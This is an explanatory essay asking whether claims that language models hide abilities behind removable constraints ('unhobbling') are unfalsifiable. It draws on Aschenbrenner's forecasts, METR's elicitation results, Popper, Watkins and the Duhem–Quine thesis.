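# Are unhobbling claims about language models unfalsifiable?

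## What is the unhobbling claim, and why is it called unfalsifiable?

Unhobbling means removing a constraint that keeps a language model from using an ability it already has. A language model is a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the term in June 2024 in an essay forecasting the next few years of artificial intelligence. He argued that the models of that time were more capable than they looked, and that many of their mistakes came from the conditions people ran them under. They had to answer with the first thing that came up, and they had hardly any tools and no long-term memory. He expected their ability to show once those constraints were removed.

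Critics reply that a claim like this is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability, and if it fails, something must have hobbled it. The accusation has been a serious one since the philosopher Karl Popper made refutability the mark of a scientific statement. The dispute also matters to safety testers. When they find that a model can't do something dangerous, they need to know whether it lacks the ability or only the right tools.

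### How developers make a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a document but not very useful. If you type a question into one, it may well produce more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

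Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers train it further on example responses, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When the rewards are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and computer code, a program can check the answer and assign the reward instead.

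Add-ons are anything that people attach to a trained model to raise its performance. The simplest is a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples of the task (a "few-shot" prompt). Another is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference these steps can make with a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A system with reasoning steps checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and correctly answered coffee bean. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, but developers now also train models to do it, so the line between add-ons and post-training is blurry. Light further training also counts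 as an add-on.

Tools let a model search the web, run code or operate a computer. A scaffold, which some people call a harness, is the software around the model that calls it repeatedly, feeds back the results, stores notes and checks outputs, so that a model which only produces text can work through a task in many steps. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elicitation means trying to find out the most a model can do on a task, using any mix of these methods.

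### Aschenbrenner's case

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner tries to explain how OpenAI's models got from GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely string sentences together, to GPT-4 in 2023, which did well on school examinations. He then projects the same progress forward to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. He credits the progress to developers using far more computing power, or compute, for training, finding more efficient training algorithms, and unhobbling the models. He counts the first two in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He calls unhobbling the hardest to quantify and defines it as fixing "obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default", which covers both unlocking latent abilities and giving models tools.

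He illustrates a hobble with a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't do mathematics. He points out that, until recently, people had language models do mathematics this way.

Aschenbrenner thinks the ability is already there because predicting text well is hard. To guess the next word of a proof or a detective story, a model has to build rich internal representations of what the text is about. A base model uses those representations only to continue random internet text. On his account, post-training and good prompting apply an existing ability to the user's problem. The idea is older than his name for it. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. They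 argued that the extra training could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert also describes post-training as elicitation. But he warns against calling its effects superficial, since base models trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out full chains of thought.

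Aschenbrenner supports the general picture with a list of past gains.

| Add-on | Where the gain appeared | What Aschenbrenner reports |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human raters' preferences | A small model with it equals a model over 100 times larger without it |
| Chain of thought | Mathematics and reasoning problems | As good as more than 10 times the effective training compute |
| Scaffold | HumanEval, a set of coding problems | GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beats GPT-4 without one |
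| Scaffold | SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks | GPT-4 goes from about 2% to 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent |
| Later post-training | MATH, a set of school competition problems | GPT-4 goes from about 50% to 72% |
| Later post-training | GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions | GPT-4 goes from about 40% to about 50% |
| Post-training, tools and scaffold together | Multi-step tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates models | 5% for the base model, 20% for GPT-4 at release, nearly 40% by 2024 |

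He also cites the growth in context length, from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to over a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini could learn to translate a language almost absent from the internet when its prompt included a dictionary and grammar of that language.

The RLHF figure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI researchers compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the same kind of model after training on human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt, so prompting alone recovered part of what RLHF had added. These results measure how much people liked the answers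 to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent in. On academic language tests, the researchers claimed only that the new training roughly maintained GPT-3's performance. Aschenbrenner says the hundredfold equivalence is in terms of rater preference, and by that measure it holds, but it should not be read as a hundredfold gain in what the model could do.

The METR figure is better evidence of ability because the agents had to complete tasks. METR (2024) assembled 195 tasks in twelve families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, and science questions with web browsing allowed, and ran a series of GPT-4 agents on them. With the same basic scaffold, the success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 30% for OpenAI's June 2023 version. METR's staff then spent what they call nontrivial effort on better prompts, more tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight candidate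 actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

So nearly all of the confirmed improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, and very little from tools and scaffolds. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatically improving a competently post-trained model is not easy, though its staff still expected substantial gains to be possible. They said they had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so its 5% score was probably too low and the total improvement overstated. Scaffolds can also hurt performance. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two well-known public scaffolds, did noticeably worse than METR's bare one on the same model.

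Aschenbrenner also lists constraints that still held models back in mid-2024: they had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, mostly answered without reasoning first, worked only in short exchanges, and had no information about the user's company or project. He expects that removing these constraints would turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague by 2027.

### Three claims in one

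Critics attack the passage between Aschenbrenner's figures and his forecast. He concedes there that GPT-4 is uneven and fails at some things a clever school pupil can do. But he thinks that "most of these limitations come down to obvious ways models are still hobbled", and that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". Together with his list of gains, these make three claims. He treats them as one thought, though they differ greatly in what it would take to show them wrong.

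A specific-gain claim is the claim that a named add-on raises a named model's score on a named task by a stated amount. For example, if METR's staff had predicted that their tools and extra computation would raise GPT-4's score on those 195 tasks by twenty points, the eight-point gain they got would have shown them wrong. These are ordinary experimental claims that are sometimes false, and a few weeks of work can show when they are.

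The most-failures claim is that removable constraints cause most of models' failures. Aschenbrenner's SWE-bench numbers show why this is hard to test. GPT-4 alone failed about 98 of every 100 tasks. With Devin's scaffold it solved 12 to 21 more, so the scaffold fixed at best about a fifth of the failures. In METR's series, all the add-ons together fixed roughly a third. Taken at face value, these figures count against "most". But a proponent can fairly answer that the benchmarks are hard by design and don't represent everyday failures, and that the scaffolds of 2024 were early ones. Both answers would lose their force if the proponent had said in advance which failures to count, which add-ons to allow and by what date. The claim can be made testable, but it isn't yet in the form Aschenbrenner gave it.

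The latent-generality claim is that a broad, general ability already lies beneath the failures. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a bright new employee five minutes into the job who hasn't read the company's documents. If GPT-4 had the documents, a memory, a computer and a month, and still couldn't do the job, it might lack the intelligence, or it might lack the skills to plan and catch its own errors over a long stretch of work. Aschenbrenner more or less expects the second. He writes that the model already has most of the raw capabilities, but that models have had little chance to learn such skills, because the internet contains few records of a month's thinking, and that they will need a new kind of training. Both explanations fit the failure equally well, because no score measures raw intelligence apart from performance. Newer agents that finish longer tasks don't show which explanation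 is right for GPT-4 either, because they use newer base models and much more post-training.

None of these claims follows from another. Many specific gains could be real even if most failures remained. Most failures could be fixable, each by its own patch, without any general ability underneath. And a general ability could exist even if no add-on tried so far brings it out. When chain of thought raises a mathematics score, the result supports the claim that chain of thought helps with mathematics. It supports the broader claims only as far as some further argument connects them to that result. Critics who have shown that nobody can test for raw intelligence tend to make the reverse mistake, dismissing unhobbling altogether, including the measured gains.

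### The soft retreat

On 16 June 2024, a self-described AI pessimist with the username fergusq published one of the sharpest versions of the charge, *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who worry about AI risk. Most of the post is about the politics and rhetoric of Aschenbrenner's series, and the argument about unhobbling is short.

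Aschenbrenner's chart puts GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler. But GPT-4 can't do everything a smart high schooler can, and Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to hobbling. Fergusq argues that the labels then describe hypothetical unhobbled versions of the models, not the real ones. Any flaw in the comparison can be dismissed as a hobble, which fergusq calls "plausible deniability". Fergusq uses the term "soft retreat" for moving from the strong claim that AI is at the level of a smart high schooler to the weak claim that it could be if unhobbled.

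Aschenbrenner holds that AI research is fairly straightforward and that companies will soon be able to run millions of AI researchers at once. As a test, Fergusq asks why, if today's models really are smart high schoolers, ten thousand of them can't do some of that research now. Fergusq expects the reply that they are hobbled, and says this would be consistent with everything Aschenbrenner has written but would undermine the story he tells.

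This overshoots in one respect. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with children highly imperfect, and what he offers for "smart high schooler" is mostly performance by the real GPT-4, which scored better than the vast majority of high schoolers on tests from the SAT to advanced placement exams. The label does describe the actual model on the tasks where that model does well. The trouble lies in how he treats the two kinds of result. A high exam score counts as a sign of intelligence. A failure at something easier counts as a sign of a constraint. Someone could run the same evidence the other way, taking the failures as the measure of the model and the exam scores as the product of all the exam-like text in its training, and nothing in the scores alone would say who was right. (Aschenbrenner does say that the tests themselves weren't in the training data, which answers a cruder version of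 the worry.)

One commenter on the Forum defended the use of orders of magnitude for unhobbling, explaining that the number estimates how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. The commenter granted that such estimates are hand-wavy and hard to make, but said this didn't imply that unhobbling isn't real. Fergusq agreed that chain of thought, scaffolding and other unhobbling techniques "really do make models better", but doubted whether they make models exponentially better and will go on doing so, as counting in orders of magnitude suggests. On LessWrong, where fergusq linked the post, another reader complained that the post objected to the mood of the series and never addressed how near AGI is.

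That is a little unfair, because fergusq does argue about the methods themselves in the footnotes. Chain of thought and scaffolds, fergusq writes, are roughly new ways of prompting that get a bit more out of a model. Longer context and further post-training involve making a new model, so fergusq considers it misleading to say that they unlock the old one. Fergusq also argues that no such method would give GPT-2, or even GPT-4, a preschooler's ability to plan its own learning. After the exchange, both sides accept the specific gains. They disagree about whether a persistent failure shows that a model lacks an ability, such as planning its own learning, or that nobody has removed some constraint yet.

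### What "unfalsifiable" can mean

Fergusq calls the theory of nuclear chain reactions falsifiable because an experiment could test it, and denies that the same is true of superintelligence, the far more capable AI that Aschenbrenner expects to follow AGI. The post never applies the word "falsifiable" to unhobbling, but "you can always blame the hobbles" makes the same accusation. That phrase combines several accusations, and they aren't all about the same thing.

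One objection is about measurement. fergusq asks what the vertical axis of Aschenbrenner's chart is supposed to show. The question is a fair one for unhobbling, and Aschenbrenner partly concedes it. He says that these gains are hard to put on one scale with compute and algorithms, and he leaves them off his graph of effective compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have raised performance as much as the add-on did. Delisle (2025) checked Aschenbrenner's numbers against public data a year later and found that they mostly held up, but still singled out unhobbling as one of the parts that most needed attacking. The lack of a common unit is a real weakness in a forecast that adds unhobbling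 to other quantities, but it doesn't make a claim unfalsifiable. METR's increase from 30% to 38%, for example, is measured in percentages of tasks, and anyone with the tasks and the model can run the test again.

Vagueness is different from unfalsifiability, because a vague claim can often be made testable by defining its terms. Aschenbrenner's passage depends on "most", "obvious" and "mostly there", but he defines none of them. A proponent who defined them would risk being proved wrong. For example, if "most" meant more than half of GPT-4's failures on SWE-bench with the scaffolds of early 2024, Aschenbrenner's own figures would already have refuted the claim.

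A third complaint is that proponents make ad hoc rescues, which are changes made only to save a hypothesis from a failed prediction and which add no new testable consequence. To show this, a critic needs a prediction that failed and an excuse that came afterwards. Fergusq supplies the excuse but has to imagine Aschenbrenner making it. On the evidence of the essay alone, the charge is weak, because Aschenbrenner published his list of constraints before anyone had removed them, so others can remove them and check the results. The charge would be stronger if proponents found a new constraint each time one was removed and the failure remained.

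Secrecy is a related but separate problem, because it keeps outsiders from running tests that the company could run. *The Refutability Gap*, a paper from January 2026, argues that many claims about language models' reasoning fail Popper's test because refuting them takes full disclosure. For example, if a model supposedly makes a new discovery, outsiders can't search the training data to check whether the discovery was already there. METR had a milder version of this problem. Its staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and they thought that full access to the model might have produced substantially stronger results.

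In its strict sense, the complaint is that no result could count against the claim. Claims of specific gains are clearly falsifiable, and the most-failures claim can be made so with some work. The latent-generality claim is vulnerable to the complaint because "hobbled" sets no limit on what counts as a hobble. Aschenbrenner does describe a disappointing outcome, in which unhobbling falls short of his hopes and the world is stuck with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. But that outcome would refute his forecast for 2027 without refuting the sentence about raw intelligence, since a defender could still say that the ability was there all along and nobody had found how to bring it out. He names no result for GPT-4 itself that would have led him to say the intelligence was missing.

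## Why can no single failure refute the claim?

Part of the reason applies to any claim that something exists. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All ravens are black" qualifies, because one white raven would refute it. "There is a white raven" doesn't qualify. Finding one would prove it, but however many black ravens people count, a white one could still be living somewhere they haven't looked.

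It seems odd that only one of these should count as scientific when the second more or less just denies the first. J. W. N. Watkins explained the difference in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) with the example of a mermaid. If she lives in a stretch of sea small enough to search completely, a complete search is certain to find her. If the searchers can cover only a random tenth of the area, their chance of finding her is one in ten, and that chance shrinks as the area grows. If the claim is only that mermaids exist somewhere, at some time, there is no reason to expect any particular search to find one, so even a believer would predict that it will fail.

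### Ravens, solvents and prompts

"Some add-on makes model M succeed at task T" has the same form as "there is a white raven". One success proves it, but even a thousand failures with different add-ons don't refute it, because the next add-on might work.

Observation can neither prove nor refute the claim that "for every failure there is a removable constraint". Watkins called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements, and his main example was "every substance has a solvent". Nobody can prove it, because there are always more substances to check, or refute it, because a solvent may still be found for any substance that has resisted so far. He sorted statements into four kinds by whether observation can prove or refute them, and claims about language models fall into the same four.

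| Form | Example from Watkins | Example about language models | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a thing and where to find it | An object of this description is at the top left of this microscope slide | This add-on raises this model's score on this test by ten points | Yes | Yes |
| All | All ravens are black | No add-on makes model M succeed at task T | No | Yes |
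| Some | Mermaids exist | Some add-on makes model M succeed at task T | Yes | No |
| All-and-some | Every substance has a solvent | For every failure there is a removable constraint | No | No |

The ten-point claim is refutable because it leaves so little open, and a gain of two points would show it false. (A defender can still blame the conditions of the test, which is a separate problem.)

Aschenbrenner wrote "most", not "every", but his claim would be hard to refute even for a fixed list of failures. If the list has 100 failures, fixing 51 proves that most were fixable. Fixing only 30 doesn't prove the opposite, since fixes for the other 70 may still turn up. A fixed list limits the "all" half of the statement, which is about the failures, but not the "some" half, which is about the fixes. Limiting that half too would take limits on add-ons and time, which Aschenbrenner left out. Philippe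 Mongin (1986), in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, notes that Watkins's result holds only if the things under discussion form an unlimited set.

Some statements of this form do pass Popper's test, and Watkins compares two that look alike. "Everybody has a mother" is testable once you add that an umbilical cord joined the two, because you can trace a person's life back and look. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" gives no indication of where to look, so failing to meet yours doesn't refute it. "This model's arithmetic mistakes all disappear when it can run code" is testable like the first statement, but "Behind every failure there is some constraint" has the same problem as the second.

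The broad claim is still meaningful and may be true. Watkins insisted that all-and-some statements are true or false and can guide research. A chemist who believes that every substance has a solvent will keep looking for one, and will sometimes find it. Similarly, an engineer who treats every failure as a problem with the prompt will keep trying new prompts, and will sometimes find one that works. This is a good working habit, but it isn't evidence that the next failure has a fix.

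We can also reject an existential claim without searching everywhere. Physicists have not inspected the whole universe for perpetual motion machines, but they reject them because such machines would break laws that have survived a great many attempts to refute them. On Popper's account, a universal statement gains acceptance by surviving severe tests, and "no add-on makes model M succeed at task T" is a universal statement. If capable people with every incentive to succeed keep trying and failing, that statement gains support, which counts against the hidden ability. Carl Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, disputed much of what Watkins wrote, but he made the related point that some all-and-some statements become testable when combined with a general law. Although one failure does not refute the claim, a long record of serious failures can make it unreasonable to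 go on believing it. How long and how serious the record must be is a matter of judgement.

### Gwern's maxim

The same asymmetry became a slogan among people who use language models soon after OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3. On 17 July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen posted on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate an answer, usually by picking words partly at random. He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so "the failure was mine".

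The maxim is a sound reply to anyone who tries one prompt, gets nonsense and concludes that GPT-3 can't do the task. Its first half needs a small correction, because a model that guesses on four-option questions will be right about a quarter of the time, so one correct answer doesn't prove knowledge. Gwern's remark about his own failures is a different kind of claim, a report of how often he found a fix. Somebody could test it by collecting the next hundred failures, spending up to a day on each and counting how many get fixed. Gwern gave no count, and he chose which failures to keep working on. It's easy to confuse the two claims, taking his experience as support for the maxim and then using the maxim to dismiss every failure that doesn't fit his experience.

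A more careful version of the claim has since appeared in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The paper includes a definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and concludes that a failed performance doesn't necessarily mean the capability is missing. The word "reliably" rules out lucky guesses, but "tried" is harder to pin down because nobody can directly observe whether a model tried.

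There is experimental evidence that a model can hold information it fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who somebody married or which company made a product, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts.

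A tester who concluded from those thousand failures that the fact had left no trace in the model would have been wrong. But the result only partly supports proponents of unhobbling. The classifier had learned from some 2,000 other questions with known answers, and it could recognise the correct answer only after the researchers supplied it. That is closer to recognising a name on a list than to remembering it. And asking again and again did not bring the knowledge out for these questions.

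### Three hundred failed prompts

Failed prompts still give evidence about how many prompts in a set work. Suppose a team defines a set of 10,000 prompts, for example every combination of certain instructions, worked examples and answer formats. They draw 300 at random and run each once on the same task, and the model fails every time. If p is the share of prompts in the set that work, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is 0.0099, and lower when p is higher, so the team can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the prompts work.

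Medical researchers do the same sum when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. Their shortcut, the "rule of three", puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at about 3 divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling trial results, gives the rule but warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless. Reviewers also have to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

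The 300 failures refute the claim that one prompt in fifty works, but not the claim that some prompt in the set works, because up to about 1% of the 10,000 prompts, or about a hundred, could still work. If exactly one worked, 300 random draws would have had a 3% chance of including it. The only way to rule it out is to run all 10,000, which is tedious but possible. The 1% limit also assumes that a working prompt succeeds every time. If it succeeds only half the time and each prompt is run once, the limit doubles to about 2%.

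The sample gives no information about prompts outside the set, and an experiment with a sample of the same size shows how much that can matter. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 short stories and pieces of practical advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and checked whether any of them solved the problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or the like. None did, and a slightly more cautious formula gave an upper limit of 1.2%. But when asked outright for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials.

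The experiment is small, and Shigemura alone judged the outputs. Listing miraculous endings is also easier than writing a good story around one. The 300 prompts came from ten scenarios in two versions, repeated five times on each of three models, so the 1.2% describes only those scenarios, not storytelling in general. Still, someone who saw only the first 300 outputs and concluded that the models could not produce such endings would have been wrong.

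Engineers who want a model to succeed don't draw prompts at random. They look at what went wrong, change the prompt and try again. This finds working prompts far more efficiently, but it means that the formula doesn't apply, and nobody can turn the engineers' failures into a percentage without knowing how often such people find a fix when one exists. People can instead agree on a budget for the search. Watkins gives the example of a man who spends years looking for a cure for a disease. No number of failed attempts refutes "a cure exists", but "a cure exists that three years' hard research would find" is false if three years of hard research find nothing. Similarly, "a competent engineer can get GPT-4 to pass this test within forty hours, using prompts alone" can be refuted. It is harder to say how evaluators should decide when they have searched enough.

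Statisticians can sometimes predict what a longer search would find. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times to list twenty mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works and counted how often each one appeared. If many theorems appeared only once or twice, there are probably many more that just missed appearing. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species in the same way. ChatGPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189 if the questioning went on a hundred times longer. ChatGPT-3.5 produced more theorems, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064.

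Extrapolating a hundredfold from a sample is a stretch, and the totals depend on the prompt and on what counts as a theorem. With lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items included, the estimate for ChatGPT-4o doubles to 2,410. But this claim about unseen knowledge could still be shown false, because it states how much is hidden and how much more of the same questioning would reveal it. Anyone willing to pay for three million queries can check whether the extra theorems appear.

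### The scaling hypothesis

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about the related scaling hypothesis, the idea that models become more able as developers use more compute to train them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) split the hypothesis into weak and strong versions in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*

The weak version is that a model's test error, its error on data held back from training, falls as a power law of compute. This means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give an exponent between about −0.1 and −0.35, so ten times the compute would cut the error by between a fifth and a little over half. They call this version easily falsifiable, because the curve could flatten, as many sceptics expect. They also call it uninteresting, because people care about error rates only as a sign of what models can do.

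The strong version of the claim is that new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think that nobody can falsify this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If an ability is missing, it may appear in the next model. They add that researchers lack good tests for machine abilities. A person's IQ score means something because people who do well on one reasoning task tend to do well on others, and they doubt that language models' scores measure the same thing.

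Part of their own evidence weakens their argument here. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that sudden jumps in the arithmetic performance of GPT models vanished when they replaced an all-or-nothing score with one that gives credit for near misses. This tested the hypothesis that abilities appear suddenly, which did badly in this case. So one part of the strong version is testable, although the bare promise that further abilities will come is not.

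Much of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument about the scaling hypothesis also applies to unhobbling, though they don't discuss it. Claims about specific gains resemble the weak scaling hypothesis, since they are easy to test and less exciting than what people infer from them. The latent-generality claim resembles the strong hypothesis, with "some add-on" in place of "some larger model". Unhobbling is harder to refute in one respect. The weak scaling hypothesis is a law, so each new model tests it, but no formula connects the gain from chain of thought to the gain from the next add-on, and a proponent who is wrong about one can still be right about another.

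In other respects, an unhobbling claim is easier to test than the strong scaling hypothesis. That hypothesis has unpredictability built into it, while nothing in the idea of unhobbling prevents a proponent from predicting which failures a given tool will fix. Unhobbling claims are also cheaper to test, because a latent ability is supposed to be in the model already and people can start searching for it today. Looking for an ability that may appear at greater scale requires training a larger model.

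### Planets that nobody had seen

Scientists often assert the existence of things they haven't found, and nobody accuses astronomers of pseudoscience for predicting a planet. If Popper's criterion condemned such predictions, that would be a good reason to drop the criterion. According to Watkins, Popper looked for such cases and found that the existential claims scientists had made were parts of larger, testable theories. His example was the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists.

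Two predictions of unseen planets show what the larger theory contributes. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet had to be, and sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Astronomers knew where to look for Vulcan too, but they searched for decades and it wasn't there. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

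Planet Nine, a planet that some astronomers think orbits far beyond Neptune, is a current example. Brown, Holman and Batygin (2024), in *A Pan-STARRS1 Search for Planet Nine*, checked sky survey data for the planet, which Brown and Batygin had predicted. Together with earlier searches, theirs ruled out 78% of the orbits and properties the prediction allowed. Holman, Napier and Kurlander (2025), in *A Pan-STARRS Search for Distant Planets*, added artificial objects to the survey data to test what their method could detect. They found 692 real objects in the solar system but no Planet Nine, and report that most of the remaining possibilities lie in the plane of the Milky Way. The planet may still exist, but each search has reduced the number of places it could be.

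Nobody can say what percentage of the search for latent ability is complete, as the 78% figure does for Brown and Batygin's planet, because nobody can list all the possible add-ons, including software not yet written. The list of constraints in Aschenbrenner's essay tells people where to look but doesn't limit the search. If the planet doesn't appear in the last 22%, Brown and Batygin will have to give it up or predict a different one, but a believer in latent ability can always add another constraint to the list.

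## Is it ever legitimate to blame the test instead of the model?

Even a precise claim about one model and one test can be defended after a bad result. Suppose somebody predicts that a model will solve 60 of 100 school mathematics problems, and it solves 12. The defender can reply, sometimes correctly, that the model ran out of space before finishing its working, or that the marking program rejected correct answers over a misplaced comma. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why this kind of reply is always available, even in physics.

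### What a failed prediction refutes

Duhem argued that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. To get one, a physicist has to add auxiliary assumptions, such as beliefs about how the instruments work and what else might affect the result. The prediction follows from the hypothesis (H) and the auxiliary assumptions (A) together, so if it fails, we can conclude only that H and A aren't both true.

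The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's own example, a dispute about light. Physicists who thought light was a stream of particles expected it to travel faster in water than in air, and those who thought it was a wave expected the reverse. Foucault compared the speeds and found that light was faster in air. Many people took this as the end of the particle theory. Duhem held that Foucault had refuted only the whole set of ideas that Newton and his successors had accepted, which included assumptions about how the particles interact with water and air. Physicists determined to keep the particle theory could have changed those assumptions instead.

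Testing a language model also involves background assumptions. Suppose a model gets a word problem about train times wrong. To conclude that it can't do such problems, the tester has to assume at least five other things. The tester can check each one in a way that doesn't depend on whether the model can do the mathematics.

| What the tester assumes | How it can be false | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
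| The model understood the instructions | It writes an essay where the marker wanted a number | Ask a very easy question in the same wording and format |
| The text reached the model in usable pieces | Models take in tokens, not letters, which can obscure spelling and long numbers | Put spaces between the letters or digits |
| The model had room to answer | It reaches the limit on output length halfway through its working | Look at where the saved outputs stop |
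| The scoring was fair | The program expects "1/2" and marks "0.5" wrong | Have a person re-mark a sample |
| The sampling was ordinary | A high randomness setting garbles the answer, or the tester counts one unlucky draw | Run the question many times at standard settings |

Any of these faults can make a model fail at something it can do, so proponents of unhobbling aren't making a logical error or cheating merely by blaming a constraint.

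In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to everything we believe. He described our beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. If you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street and then see none there, you can give up the belief, or you can decide that you are on the wrong street, were mistaken about what brick looks like, or are hallucinating. Quine thought that people could keep any belief "come what may" if they made drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis.

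Taken alone, the thesis would excuse any failure. Someone who believed that GPT-2 was a genius could keep that belief however often it failed, by supposing that nobody had yet asked the question properly. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, replied to Quine in 1990 that although it is possible to save any belief, nobody has shown that it is always reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this reply is a little quick, because on Quine's view our standards of reasonableness are part of the web of beliefs and could be revised too. That is a difficulty for a general theory of knowledge, but it matters much less here, because the two sides in the unhobbling dispute disagree about whether particular excuses are any good, and neither proposes to give up controls, repeat runs or ordinary statistics.

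### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier's two planets, one real and one imaginary, were both excuses of this kind. The calculated orbit of Uranus depended on Newton's laws and on the assumption that the solar system had seven planets. When Uranus strayed from that orbit, Le Verrier and, independently, Adams kept the laws and proposed an eighth planet. After Galle found Neptune, anyone with a good telescope could see it without knowing about the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit, so astronomers had evidence for the excuse apart from the problem it was meant to solve.

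Le Verrier applied the same laws and method to Mercury, which led him to propose a planet called Vulcan. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, a psychologist's account of why beliefs survive contrary evidence, mentions that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed and that many astronomers reported seeing it. The hypothesis was reasonable when he proposed it, but became a bad one as the searches failed and people went on believing in it.

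It's hard to tell a good excuse for a model's failure from a bad one without checking it. "The output limit was too short" is a good excuse if it is true, because we can check it in two ways. The saved outputs should break off in the middle of the working, and a longer limit should bring more correct answers. If every output instead finishes with a confident wrong answer, the limit didn't cause the failure. "Nobody has found the right prompt yet" is worse than a mistaken claim about the limit, because it doesn't suggest where to look for evidence.

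Popper knew that defenders can always save a theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he noted that they can add a hypothesis for the purpose, change a definition, or doubt the experimenter or the cleverness of the theorist. Similar moves appear in arguments about language models, where a defender can name a new constraint, loosen the meaning of "can do", complain about the benchmark, or suggest that the critic is bad at prompting. Popper quoted the chemist Joseph Black, whose lectures appeared in 1803: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

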